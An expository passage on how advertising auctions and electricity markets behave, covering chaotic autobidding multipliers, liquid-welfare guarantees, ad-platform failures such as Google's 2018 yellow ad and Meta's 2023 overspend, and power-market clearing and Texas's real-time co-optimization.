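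Chaos from large steps needs only two bidders and two items. Take the two shops from the earlier example and start them with the same multiplier, m. Each wins its preferred slot, worth 2, and pays the other's bid, which is 1 × m. The slack is 2 − m. Anagnostides and colleagues used an update that multiplies instead of adding:

new m = m × exp(η × (2 − m))

The balance point is still 2. The table shows what happens with different step sizes when the multipliers start at 1, and how a slightly different start changes the last case.

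| Update | η = 0.9 | η = 1.0986 | η = 1.5 | η = 1.5, starting 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 3.00 | 4.48 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 3.00 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 1.00 | 3.34 | 2.92 |
| 7 | 2.11 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
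| 12 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

With a step size of 0.9, each update overshoots 2, but by less each time. With a step size above 1, the overshoot no longer shrinks to zero. At 1.0986, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 3. At 1.5, the multiplier follows no repeating pattern, and a 1 percent difference at the start grows to almost a fivefold difference after twelve updates. The formal proof of chaos for these values covers step sizes of about 1.61 and above.

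Chaos is easy to prevent in this example. Return-target autobidders have no good reason to use a multiplier below 1, and if the software enforces that floor, the bids settle into a simple two-step cycle. Smaller step sizes also prevent chaos. The example therefore shows the risk of careless tuning more than it shows that autobidding must be chaotic.

Afiouni and Kroer found that budget pacing has a single equilibrium, and that simple adjustment rules reach it, if each bidder's spending depends more on its own multiplier than on all its rivals' multipliers combined. When a rival bids more, a bidder pays more for the items it still wins but loses others, which reduces its spending. These effects largely offset each other if enough rivals of similar strength compete for every type of item, regardless of the total number of bidders in the market.

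The risk is greatest where an advertiser wins easily and a much weaker rival sets its price. The advertiser's spending then rises and falls with the rival's bids, and small changes to the advertiser's own multiplier don't affect it. The winners in the ring of three and the partner bidders in the Chua market are in this position. Afiouni and Kroer's proof applies to budgets, not return targets, and assumes steady market conditions, but it may explain why pacing works better in practice than the worst cases suggest.

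### Unpredictable bids, acceptable averages

An advertiser cares about what it gets for its money over a week or a month, and this can be steady even if individual bids are not. In the chaotic column of the table, the multiplier averages 2.01 from update 0 to update 11, or 2.10 with the slightly higher start. Each shop therefore pays close to $2 on average for a slot worth $2, although the price in any one round may be 11 cents or more than $4. The update rule pulls the average toward 2, because a long run of prices above $2 would drive the multiplier down. Both shops also keep winning the slots they prefer, so the chaos wastes no value.

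Other chaotic markets do lose value. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a single autobidder that faces many small items with different reserve prices. If its multiplier settles, the autobidder wins items worth 2 per round. With a step size of 3, the multiplier swings chaotically, so the autobidder overpays in some rounds and misses bargains in others. It then wins items worth an average of only 1.33 per round, though it still meets its return target on average.

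Gaitonde and colleagues, and later Lucier and colleagues, proved a limit on how much liquid welfare a market can lose. Liquid welfare is the most advertisers would pay for what they receive, so an advertiser with a $100 budget that wins clicks worth $150 counts for $100. If all advertisers with budgets use the pacing algorithm described above, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the best achievable, minus an error that becomes negligible per auction as the number of auctions grows. The result holds whether or not the bids settle, and it covers first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions.

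The proof splits the rounds into those in which an advertiser bids its full value and those in which pacing lowers its bid. If the advertiser bids its full value and loses, someone else paid at least that much, so the platform's revenue covers the lost value. While pacing lowers its bid, the advertiser's spending averages close to the target rate. Its contribution to welfare could not average more than that rate under any other outcome, because the budget caps it. The best possible welfare is therefore at most actual welfare plus revenue, apart from the small error. Revenue cannot exceed welfare, because advertisers pay no more in total than they are willing to, so the best possible welfare is at most about twice the actual welfare.

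Lucier and colleagues extended the guarantee to advertisers that also have return targets. Their algorithm always meets every limit, not just on average. In their simulations the bids did not always settle, but the algorithm performed well either way.

A guarantee of half the potential value is weak, since a market that wasted 40 percent would still meet it. But markets that settle can also waste this much. Suppose the two shops value their preferred slots at $10 instead of $2 and still value the other slots at $1. There is then a stable outcome in which one shop wins both slots, for a total value of $11 out of a possible $20. The ratio approaches one half as the gap between the two values grows, so the worst-case guarantee is no worse for markets that fail to settle.

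The guarantee also assumes that advertisers' values can vary from one auction to the next but that their distribution stays the same, which rules out a holiday rush or a sudden change in demand. It also assumes that all the advertisers use algorithms of the right type. That is reasonable when the platform supplies the software, but the guarantee does not cover agents that learn their own strategies, which may include keeping prices high together.

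### What happens in real ad auctions

The clearest evidence of cycling in a live market is still the sawtooth pattern in bids at Overture, which Edelman and Ostrovsky found for most keywords and most of the time. Automated bidding made the cycling worse. The advertiser that valued the top place most held it only about half the time. For keywords with at least ten bidders, Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction with honest bidding would have brought in at least 7 percent more revenue.

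Their evidence that strategic bidding continued under second-price rules came from recording the top ad for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. The median time an ad stayed on top was 14 minutes on both sites. In some markets the top ad changed much less often, and for "car rent" on Yahoo the median was almost twelve days. Rankings can change for reasons other than strategic bidding, such as an exhausted budget, so this evidence is weaker than the Overture bids. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* uses bidding records from two leading search engines and reports cycles in which prices climb and then collapse.

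These older cycles came from advertisers competing for position on individual keywords, not from autobidders pursuing a budget or return target across thousands of auctions. They show that bids in live ad auctions can keep changing for months without the auctions breaking down, but they are not evidence of chaos. Paes Leme et al. and Anagnostides et al. designed their markets to produce complex behavior, with items and values that never change.

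Gaitonde and colleagues came closer to present conditions by simulating bidding in about 2.4 million auctions from Microsoft's Bing, randomly sampled from one week in April 2022. They kept the real budgets and click predictions but replaced the bids of most active campaigns with those of a pacing algorithm. They then compared each campaign's results with those of the best fixed multiplier, chosen in hindsight. In second-price auctions, the total shortfall grew roughly as the number of auctions to the power 0.57. At that rate, 100 times as many auctions would produce about 14 times the total shortfall, so the shortfall per auction would fall by about 86 percent.

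Changing the algorithm made little difference to the market as a whole. Liquid welfare differed by about 1 percent between the best and worst of the four methods tested. The simulation had a single winner per auction and reused the same week of data, so it could not show how well the bidders would perform after a sudden change in demand.

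## Why advertising auctions survive their own errors

Advertising auctions keep working when bids never settle, servers fail, software malfunctions or someone places the wrong order. Careful engineering explains part of this, and the nature of the product explains the rest, since a platform can briefly leave an ad space empty and correct the bill afterward.

### Deadlines and empty spaces

When a website has an ad space to sell, Google's exchange invites outside bidding software to respond. It waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of ad and auction. According to Google's *Real-time Bidding*, the exchange excludes any later response. If one bidder out of ten is late, the website may earn slightly less for that space. If all ten are late, the space can stay empty or show some other ad, and the next auction begins as usual.

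A search engine can send its page without ads, and sometimes a weaker result is good enough. Google says its ad personalization platform has little time for each decision and may have to fall back on something like generic ad content.

Slow bidders also lose business. According to Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application*, bidders that want to compete for ads at a given location should miss the deadline on no more than 2 percent of requests. PPC Land's *Real-time bidding* adds that unreadable responses also count as errors, and that Google throttles bidders with high error rates. A broken bidder therefore receives fewer requests, and the auctions continue without it.

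### Counting every click once

A platform can tolerate losing an auction, but it has to keep track of clicks because they determine what advertisers owe. *High-Availability at Massive Scale*, a 2015 paper by the Google engineers Gupta and Shute, describes how the company learned to do this over more than ten years. The details are now out of date, but the paper is unusually frank about what went wrong.

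Google's first systems ran in one datacenter and could keep working when machines broke, but not when the whole site failed. The next generation had a second datacenter on standby. This worked badly, because engineers seldom used the switchover procedure and could not test all of it without causing an outage. Several times, teams spent days restoring systems piece by piece. Even deciding whether to switch was difficult, because a team might expect a repair to take one hour and the switch to take 90 minutes, without being sure of either estimate.

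Google then redesigned the systems to run continuously in several datacenters, typically three, each doing a third of the work. If one fails, the other two do half each. The ordinary load-balancing software makes this change, so there is no separate emergency procedure to go wrong. The new design also needed less equipment. With a standby, each of the two sites needed enough capacity for all the work, plus 50 percent to catch up after a delay, for a total capacity of three times the normal load. Three active sites needed a total capacity of only 1.7 times the normal load.

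Several datacenters processed the same records, so two of them might charge for the same click. Google prevented this with a shared register of processed clicks, and kept copies of it in different regions. A datacenter could release a click record only after most of the copies had accepted the click's identification number. Any other datacenter that tried to process the click would find its number already registered. When an outage hit one of two datacenters, the other took over all the work without human help.

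Gupta and Shute wrote that such systems often aimed for 99.99 to 99.999 percent availability, which allows between 1 and 13 minutes of failure every three months. A system could count as available without responding instantly. In one of their examples, it met its target if it fully processed 99.9 percent of events within three minutes. The auction must produce a result in less than a second, but the accounts can be updated later because the advertiser has not yet received a bill.

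### Bills that Google can correct

The delay before billing also gives the platform time to remove invalid clicks, such as those from bots, accidental taps and competitors trying to waste an advertiser's money. According to Google's *About invalid traffic*, the company doesn't charge for invalid clicks that it finds before the end of the monthly billing cycle, and it returns their cost to the campaign's budget. If it finds them later, it gives a credit "where appropriate and possible". Google was already combining automatic filters with later credits in 2006, according to its *Invalid click credits*.

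Google's *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report* describes a report that shows advertisers how much credit they received for invalid activity on each search campaign. Google does not tell them whether it rejected a particular click, because it says this would help fraudsters avoid detection. Advertisers can ask for an investigation, but only of the last 60 days. An independent firm audits Google's filters every year, but advertisers still pay for any invalid clicks the filters miss.

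Google also limits what it charges when software spends too much. Google's *About spending limits* gives the maximum for most campaigns as twice the average daily budget on any one day and 30.4 times that budget in a month. An advertiser with a daily budget of $10 therefore pays at most $20 in a day. If data arrive late and the software doesn't stop the ads until they have received $23 worth of clicks, Google covers the other $3.

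Advertisers who set budget limits in another company's software do not have the same protection for those limits. NinjaCat's *Incident* reports that its budgeting tool, Shape, received some Google spending figures late for about eleven days, so campaigns could exceed their budgets before the tool reacted.

A spending limit also does not prevent an unwelcome increase in spending below the limit. On 1 June 2026 Google changed how it paces spending on campaigns that advertisers switch off on certain days of the week. For a campaign with a $100 daily budget that ran 20 days a month, Google used to aim to spend $2,000 a month. It now aims to spend $3,040, although the limits have not changed.

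### A thousand errors, or a million at once

Large numbers of small auctions make errors predictable, as long as the errors are independent. Suppose a platform holds one million auctions and each has a 0.1 percent chance of an error. It should expect 1,000 errors. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that figure, is:

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

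Suppose a platform runs one million auctions, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. About 95 percent of the time, the number of errors will be between 940 and 1,060. If each auction is worth five cents, roughly Google's average revenue per search, and each error loses the full amount, the platform loses about $50 out of $50,000. The loss would rarely differ from $50 by more than a few dollars, so the platform can treat it as an ordinary cost.

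If all the auctions share one setting, and that setting has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or one million. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which each group of 1,000 auctions has its own setting.

| Source of error | Expected errors | Standard deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each auction fails independently | 1,000 | about 32 | Almost always 900 to 1,100 errors |
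| 1,000 separate groups, each failing as a whole | 1,000 | about 1,000 | No errors 37 percent of the time; 3,000 or fewer 98 percent of the time |
| One setting shared by all auctions | 1,000 | about 31,600 | Usually no errors, but a one-in-1,000 chance of a million |

Even a weak link between auctions matters. If ρ is the average correlation between errors in any two auctions, the standard deviation becomes:

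√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.001 between errors raises the standard deviation of the error count from 32 to about 1,000, as in the table's middle row. If errors were independent, holding a hundred times as many auctions would make the standard deviation ten times smaller relative to the average. At this correlation, it would stay about as large as the average, however many auctions the platform held.

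### Testing a change on a small share of traffic

A platform's auctions have to share software, so platforms try to find faults before they reach every auction. *Trust But Canary* (2026), a Meta podcast episode with two of the company's engineers, describes how Meta makes configuration changes. Meta first applies a change to a small part of the system, a practice called canarying, then extends it in stages, running health checks along the way to detect problems.

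The same arithmetic shows how large a test needs to be. Suppose a new setting doubles the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. In a test on 10,000 auctions, the platform should see about 20 errors instead of 10. That would look suspicious, but by luck the faulty setting could produce only 14. In 100,000 auctions, the platform should see about 200 errors instead of 100, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. At 14 billion searches a day, 1 percent of Google's traffic supplies 100,000 searches in about a minute. High volume makes a shared fault much quicker to find in a test, but it gives no protection once the fault has reached every auction.

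Platforms can also split traffic to compare two working rules, as Yahoo did in a field experiment on reserve prices. Either kind of test works only if the platform measures the right thing. A crash is obvious within seconds, but a setting that buys clicks from people who never become customers may look normal for days. The tests also cover only changes to the platform's software, and don't check an advertiser's instructions.

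### The yellow ad of December 2018

On 4 December 2018, one of a group of Google trainees learning how to buy advertising mistakenly submitted a live order, according to The Irish Times' *Google mistakenly floods internet with dummy ads*, a reprint of a Financial Times report. The resulting ad, a blank yellow rectangle, appeared on websites and apps in the United States and Australia for about 45 minutes. BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake* reports that several exchanges run by other companies also carried it.

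AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops!* puts the order's price at more than $20 per thousand views, and The Irish Times puts it at more than $25, when the market price was $2 to $4. Hourly spending rose by 840 percent at Mediavine, a firm that manages ads for websites. AdExchanger confirmed at least $1.6 million in total spending, and its sources thought the total might exceed $10 million.

The auctions worked properly, since each sold its space to a bidder that had offered a high price. The mistake was in a single order that millions of auctions shared. A limit on individual bids would have helped little unless it was very tight. Google's *Bid filtering* describes a cap of $5,000 per thousand views, which guards against "bugs and misconfigurations" in outside bidding software, but the yellow ad's price was only about 1/200 of that.

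A limit on total spending would have worked better. At $20 per thousand views, $1.6 million buys 80 million views, or about 30,000 a second. The order was spending roughly $600 a second and would have reached a $1,000 limit in less than two seconds. Even if the software had received its spending figures a minute late, it would have overspent by about $36,000.

Website owners saw their income jump and worried, with reason, that nobody would pay. Exchanges regularly take back money for invalid traffic, and a small buyer might not have had the funds. Google paid for the ads and promised new safeguards. It also said the mistake had not affected other advertisers, which is hard to reconcile with AdExchanger's report that the yellow ad displaced other buyers. However, an advertiser that lost those auctions kept its money and could bid again an hour later.

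Software can now make this kind of mistake too. *The week AI agents got the ad account* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI agents gained the ability to change live advertising campaigns in late August 2026. An agent that can place orders needs a firm spending limit at least as much as a trainee does.

### Meta's overspending in April 2023

A fault at Meta, which owns Facebook, did more damage because it affected thousands of advertisers who had placed no mistaken orders. Early on 23 April 2023, its ad system began spending whole daily budgets within a few hours instead of spreading them over the day. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* estimated the misspent money at tens of millions of dollars, "likely even hundreds of millions". Meta did not publish a total.

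The auction made the fault worse because so many budgets were competing during the same few hours that each advertiser's extra spending raised the price for the others. The head of the analytics firm Varos called it a "bidding war for nothing". MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* reports Varos data on about 3,000 advertisers. About 36 percent paid at least twice the normal price per view, and another third paid significantly more than normal.

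Reports disagree about whether cost caps, which limit what an advertiser pays for each sale or other result, protected advertisers. MediaPost says companies with cost caps escaped the problem, whereas AdExchanger says the caps stopped working, apparently in accounts that used a particular Meta feature. Both reports may be correct about different accounts.

AdExchanger describes a woman who sold homemade clothing online and usually spent $50 to $150 on ads on a Sunday. She had two safeguards, a cost cap and a daily budget. She trusted the cap to prevent waste, so she set the budget at $10,000 to let her ads continue if sales suddenly took off. When the cap failed, her account spent $12,500 with almost no result. Meta could describe this as normal because its rules allowed spending of up to 125 percent of the daily budget.

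Meta refused her first refund request. Under its policy, all refunds were "at our sole discretion", and it handled requests case by case. Agency executives told AdExchanger that their Meta contacts had led them to expect half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as advertising credit. Some refunds began on 12 May, but the amounts were inconsistent and many smaller advertisers waited longer, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug* explains that some advertisers had no budget for new ads until the money came back. The clothing seller borrowed money to cover the shortfall.

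Google handled a similar fault more smoothly in November 2021, when its Smart Bidding autobidder overspent on shopping ads for nine hours. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issued Credits For Shopping Ads CPC Bug* reports that Google began issuing credits about two weeks later. Google emailed an affected advertiser to explain the credit, whereas Meta mostly left advertisers to discover the problem and ask.

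### Four conditions for cheap failure

Errors in ad auctions do little damage when each auction has small stakes, errors are independent, the default result is harmless, and money can compensate for any remaining harm. Independence is the easiest of these conditions to lose, because a single order can repeat the same error across many auctions. Each view of the yellow ad cost only two or three cents, but one order bought at least tens of millions of views.

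A harmless default helps only if the fault triggers it. Late bids trigger it because the exchange leaves them out. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads bug stalls spending for New Customer Acquisition* (2025) describes a Google fault in May 2025 that also triggered it, by stopping some campaigns aimed at new customers from spending. Those advertisers may have lost sales, but they kept their budgets. But Meta's software kept placing valid bids on time, so the auctions included them. Electricity auctions need fallback procedures because an empty result would be harmful.

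Compensating for an auction's errors requires accurate records, someone able and willing to pay, and a victim who can wait for the money. Money also cannot undo every harm. In 2024 a fault at Google caused some merchants' products to appear in other advertisers' ads, which let those advertisers see data that was not theirs. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Emails Advertisers On Ad Bug* (2024) reports that Google promised credits for the misplaced ads but could only ask the recipients of the exposed data to delete it.

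## How a power market turns bids into instructions

A power market begins making decisions the day before the power is needed, because some plants take hours to start. It then corrects those decisions in stages as the forecasts improve. A search platform can instead settle everything about an ad space in one auction, a moment before the page appears.

### From the day before to the last few seconds

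In many parts of the United States, a nonprofit regional operator runs all the stages. In the first, a day-ahead auction, the operator picks the cheapest offers from plant owners for each hour of the next day, according to the federal energy regulator FERC's page *Energy Markets*.

The result binds the owners financially. They can deliver less than they sold, as long as they pay for the replacement power. Suppose an owner sells 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour in the day-ahead market at $30 per megawatt-hour, but the plant produces only 90 MW on the day, when the real-time price is $50. The owner keeps the $3,000 from the day-ahead sale but has to buy the missing 10 MW for $500.

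Financial commitments from the day-ahead auction don't guarantee that enough plants will be running, because buyers may have ordered less than they will use and traders who own no plants can also sell. *System and Market Operations Tutorial* (Ela, Chen and Gillain, 2025) describes the check that follows, called reliability unit commitment. The operator replaces the buyers' bids with its own forecasts of demand and wind, then looks for the cheapest way to start any extra plants it needs. Its order to start a plant is physically binding.

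Such orders rely on forecasts made long in advance. Plants that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered to start took about three hours on average to do so from 2017 to 2020, and have taken almost seven since 2021, according to *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026). McDonald, who heads the independent team that monitors the market, adds that ERCOT increasingly struggles to forecast how much charge batteries will have left.

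Operators repeat the check during the day. ERCOT's *Texas Nodal Process Timeline* (2008) already included an hourly commitment run, and the Midcontinent operator, MISO, has one that looks three hours ahead. Fewer plants can still start in time as delivery approaches.

After that, the operator can only adjust plants that are already running or can start very quickly. Every five minutes, its software clears the real-time market and sends each plant an output instruction and a price, as ERCOT's *Wholesale 101* (2023) explains. These instructions are physically binding. The same market settles any difference between what a plant sold the day before and what it delivers, so US operators don't need a separate balancing market.

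Demand keeps changing between runs of the auction. An automatic controller measures the grid's frequency, which drifts when supply and demand don't match, and sends new signals every few seconds to plants and batteries that have sold a service called regulation. In the US, the auction only chooses which providers stand ready to supply this service. The controller then sets how much each one produces, without new bids.

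### The clearing problem

At its core, the software solves the same problem in the day-ahead and real-time markets. It looks for the cheapest set of offers that the grid can physically deliver:

minimize Σ c · q

subject to:

- at every node, generation − net outflow = demand
- on every line, −F ≤ flow ≤ F
- for every generator, 0 ≤ q ≤ Q

A node is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. For each offer, c is the price and q is the accepted quantity. Q is the most the generator can produce, and F is the most a line can carry in either direction.

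*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) sets out the standard version, which also has an equation linking the flow on each line to the voltage angles at its two ends. The operator needs this equation because power divides among all the available paths, and the operator can't choose its route. A cheap plant can therefore overload a line far from the direct route to its customers.

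The equation is a linear approximation of how alternating current behaves. According to the National Academies, solving the accurate version while also choosing which plants to start would take much more computing power or a new formulation. Operators correct for the approximation by manually issuing instructions outside the market.

In practice, the problem is large. Ela and colleagues report that MISO's network has 45,000 nodes and about 1,400 generators. A large operator may check some 7,000 line limits selected in advance, plus any others that its security analysis finds. Flows must stay within limits even if any one line or generator fails, so a line can restrict the market while it still has spare capacity. In February 2026, much of the congestion in West Texas came from a single line, between Hargrove and Twin Buttes, that would have overloaded if a larger double line had failed.

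The calculation also produces the prices. Each node's balance constraint has a multiplier (unrelated to an autobidder's bid multiplier), which is the amount the total cost would rise if demand at that node rose by 1 MW. This amount is the locational marginal price. The mid-Atlantic operator's manual, PJM (2020), splits it into an energy price shared by the whole grid and two parts that vary by location, one for congestion and one for energy lost in the lines.

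### Two nodes and one line

A simple example is a grid with two nodes and no losses. At node A, generators offer 200 MW at $20. At node B, a generator offers 80 MW at $50 and customers need 150 MW. A line between the nodes carries at most 100 MW.

Without the line limit, A would supply everything and the price would be $20 at both nodes. With the limit, A supplies 100 MW and B has to supply the other 50 MW, even though half of A's cheaper capacity is unused.

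The price at each node is the cost of supplying one more megawatt of demand there. At A, an idle generator can supply it for $20. The line to B is full, so an extra megawatt there has to come from B's own generator at $50. The line limit also has a multiplier, which is the value of one more megawatt of line capacity. If the line could carry 101 MW, A would supply one more megawatt and B one less, saving $30 an hour, which equals the difference between the two prices.

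| | No line limit | 100 MW limit | 100 MW limit, B's generator cut to 40 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplies | 150 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| B supplies | 0 MW | 50 MW | 40 MW |
| Demand not served | 0 MW | 0 MW | 10 MW |
| Price at A | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Price at B | $20 | $50 | Set by a penalty or a cap |
| Generation cost per hour | $3,000 | $4,500 | $4,000 |

In the middle case, customers pay $7,500 an hour (150 MW at $50). A's generators receive $2,000 and B's $2,500. The remaining $3,000 is the congestion surplus, which equals the 100 MW on the line times the $30 price difference.

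US operators sell rights to this money instead of keeping it as profit, and someone who held the rights to all 100 MW from A to B would receive the full $3,000. A retailer with customers at B could use these rights to protect itself against the higher price there. In April 2026, Texas collected enough congestion money to pay every holder in full, according to Collins's *Commercial Markets Update* (2026).

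If a fault cuts B's generator to 40 MW, that output and the 100 MW from the line give customers 140 MW when they need 150. A still has 100 MW idle, but the line is full, so no price can bring more of it to B. The software therefore has to break the balance constraint, and the penalty price for doing so, or a price cap, sets the price at B. If that price is $5,000 per megawatt-hour, the congestion surplus rises to $498,000 an hour, but customers are still 10 MW short.

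A high price helps if a battery at B can discharge or a factory there is willing to stop work. Otherwise the operator has to resort to load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In an advertising auction, those who bid too little go without, but most electricity customers never submit a bid, so the operator can't tell which of them would least mind losing power.

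### Plants that are either on or off

The two-node example assumed that each generator could produce any amount up to its maximum. Many real plants have a minimum output and a start-up cost. They may also have to stay on or off for several hours at a time, and some can start only a limited number of times a day.

Suppose a town needs 110 MW for one hour. Plant C can supply any amount up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Plant D is either off or running at 40 MW, and it costs $1,000 to start plus $50 per megawatt-hour. To serve the last 10 MW, the operator has to start D and turn C down to 70 MW. C's power costs $1,400 and D's costs $3,000, including the start-up, for a total of $4,400.

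One more megawatt would come from C, so the price is $20. D then earns $800 for an hour that cost it $3,000. It would need a price of $75 to break even. But at $75, C would earn more by selling all 100 MW, and the two plants would produce 30 MW too much, so no single price gives both plants a reason to follow their instructions.

US operators solve this with a side payment, called a make-whole or uplift payment. The price stays at $20, and the operator pays D the missing $2,200 and charges customers for it. This keeps D in business, but the price no longer reflects half of the town's $4,400 bill. An investor looking at prices would see little reason to build a plant that could replace D at a lower cost.

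Calculating prices separately from the instructions can shrink the side payment. PS-Wiki's *Energy Market* quotes PJM's manual, under which a dispatch run sets the outputs and a pricing run follows. The pricing run can treat D as if it could supply just the 10 MW that C cannot. D then sets the price at $50 and needs only $1,000 more, to cover its start-up cost. But C, which is instructed to produce 70 MW at a cost of $20, could now profit by producing more at the $50 price, so the operator has to pay C for holding back or penalize it if it doesn't.

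On-off decisions also make the problem much harder to solve, because each one doubles the number of possible combinations. The solver therefore stops once its answer is provably within a small margin of the best possible. Two such answers may cost almost the same but start different plants, which matters a great deal to their owners.

### Who clears the market in Europe

A US operator clears the market and directs the plants. In Europe, power exchanges take bids and set prices, while separate grid operators own the lines and keep the system stable.

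The exchanges pool their bids in the joint day-ahead auction, which closes at noon. A single algorithm, Euphemia, clears the auction for 26 countries. In 2023, the auction traded 1,696 terawatt-hours. According to Energi Media's *Electricity Markets Must Evolve, IEA Warns* (2026), it regularly handles more than 400,000 bids an hour.

A European owner can make one offer for a whole portfolio of plants. After the auction, the owner decides which plants will run and tells the grid operator. Owners can then correct their positions in three further auctions, at 15:00 and 22:00 the day before delivery and at 10:00 on the day of delivery, or by trading continuously. Continuous trading is first come, first served, and two orders match if their prices are compatible and the grid still has capacity to carry power between their locations. The traders don't pay for using that capacity.

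| Stage | US regional markets | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead auction | The operator clears it; results bind financially | The exchanges clear it; sellers must deliver or pay for the imbalance |
| Starting slow plants | The operator can order a start | The owner decides |
| Changes during the day | The operator repeats its checks | Owners trade with each other, and each trade binds both sides |
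| Real-time dispatch | The operator instructs each plant every five minutes | Owners follow their own schedules |
| Balancing market | Part of real-time dispatch | Grid operators buy changes in output, which bind physically |
| Automatic control | Signals go to plants that have sold regulation | Signals go to plants with accepted PICASSO bids |

Europe also handles on-off plants differently. D's owner could submit a block order, an offer to sell either 40 MW or nothing, at a minimum price of $75. The European auction makes no side payments, so it never accepts an order that would lose money at the clearing price. Suppose the buyers of the last 10 MW would pay up to $300. Accepting D would require a price of at least $75, but at that price C would also have to sell its full 100 MW, and supply would exceed demand. Euphemia would therefore reject D. The price would rise to $300, the buyers of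 the last 10 MW would go without, and D would stay off even though the price was four times its minimum.

A US operator would start D here, because doing so adds $2,400 to the cost and supplies power that the last buyers value at $3,000. The European rule gives up that $600 gain, but no part of the bill is hidden. The loss is probably smaller in practice, since a large auction usually has other bids that help a block fit.

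Europe's prices also cover whole zones, often entire countries, and the auction ignores most limits on the lines inside a zone. If A and B from the two-node example were in one zone, the auction would buy all 150 MW from A at $20. The grid operator would then have to move 50 MW of production from A to B. If it paid B $2,500 for this and recovered the $1,000 that A saved, the total bill would be $4,500, the same as the generation cost with separate prices. The same plants would run, but B's customers would see a price of $20 and have no reason to use less.

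Zones let one auction clear a much larger area. Ela and colleagues compare more than 900 gigawatts in Europe's joint auction with about 180 in the largest US market, and note that extending local prices across several US regions would be legally and computationally difficult. Neither approach has an obvious reliability advantage. The International Energy Agency found that customers in the European, US, Japanese and Australian markets it studied had secure supply more than 99.9 percent of the time over five years, though that threshold would allow almost nine hours of failure a year.

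### Texas clears energy and reserves together

Operators also buy reserves, capacity that a plant or battery keeps free in case something fails or demand jumps. A megawatt held in reserve can't also be sold as energy, so buying more of one leaves less capacity for the other.

Suppose plant X can produce 100 MW at $20 per MWh and plant Y can produce 100 MW at $50 per MWh. Customers need 120 MW, and the operator wants another 30 MW in reserve. If an earlier auction has already assigned the reserve to X, then X can produce only 70 MW, Y has to produce 50 MW, and the power costs $3,900 for the hour. If the software schedules production and reserve together, it assigns the reserve to Y, which has capacity to spare. X then produces 100 MW and Y produces 20 MW, for $3,000.

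Joint clearing also sets a sensible price for the reserve. Here it is zero, because Y gives up nothing by holding the reserve. If Y could hold only 20 MW, X would have to hold back the other 10, and the reserve price would be $30, the profit X would lose by not selling that energy at $50.

Joint clearing of energy and reserves is common in US markets, but Texas adopted it late. ERCOT used to fix reserves the day before, and its real-time software dispatched only energy (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). The software also modeled each battery as two devices, a generator and an adjustable load. Since 5 December 2025, it has modeled each battery as one device, and every five minutes it assigns each available megawatt to energy or reserve, whichever is worth more.

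ERCOT tested the change in steps. Parakkuth (2025), in *Real-Time Co-Optimization Implementation Update*, lists open-loop trials in July and August, in which the new software ran without controlling the grid, followed by two closed-loop tests in September and October, in which it controlled the grid. ERCOT switched over at midnight. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026) describes "smooth sailing" in the real-time market.

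The clearest early result is that ERCOT orders fewer plants to start. Collins told ERCOT's board that the hours plants ran under such orders fell 67 percent from November to December 2025, and that two-thirds of December's ordered hours came before the switch on the 5th. Collins described a decline except during Winter Storm Fern in January. February 2026 was the first month in more than two years with no such orders. March had 39, according to ERCOT (2026), but April had less of this activity than April of either previous year.

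Joint clearing probably helped. Most of December's orders were meant to relieve overloaded lines, and the software can now often do that by moving reserves from one plant to another. But February was mild, and Collins notes that market participants had also begun submitting better data.

The evidence on prices is weaker. Sheldon (2026), in *6 Months in Review*, compared December 2025 to June 2026 with the same months a year earlier, leaving out the winter storm:

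| Average energy price per megawatt-hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead | $30.99 | $26.19 | −15.5% |
| Real-time | $30.20 | $26.69 | −11.6% |

Sheldon, an analyst at the data firm Yes Energy, sees this as a sign that joint clearing works, but solar's share of generation also grew by about 5 percentage points in the same comparison. McDonald attributes recent prices to a surplus of supply that began before the switch. The charge that Texas adds when reserves run low averaged $7.46 per megawatt-hour in 2021. By 2025 it had fallen to 2 cents, so joint clearing had almost no shortage pricing left to remove. Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, credit solar and batteries for low prices the following summer. When the new system started, ERCOT (2025) projected savings of more than $1 billion a year, but a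 comparison of average prices can't show whether Texas is getting them.

Most reserves also became cheaper. The exception was non-spinning reserve, which comes mainly from plants that can start within about half an hour. Its price rose from an average of $2.20 in the three months before the change to $3.80 in the last three weeks of December, according to Modo Energy's *ME BESS ERCOT December 2025* (2026). Sheldon's explanation is that the software uses a demand curve that doesn't match ERCOT's purchasing plan, so it registers a shortage that doesn't exist and buys too much.

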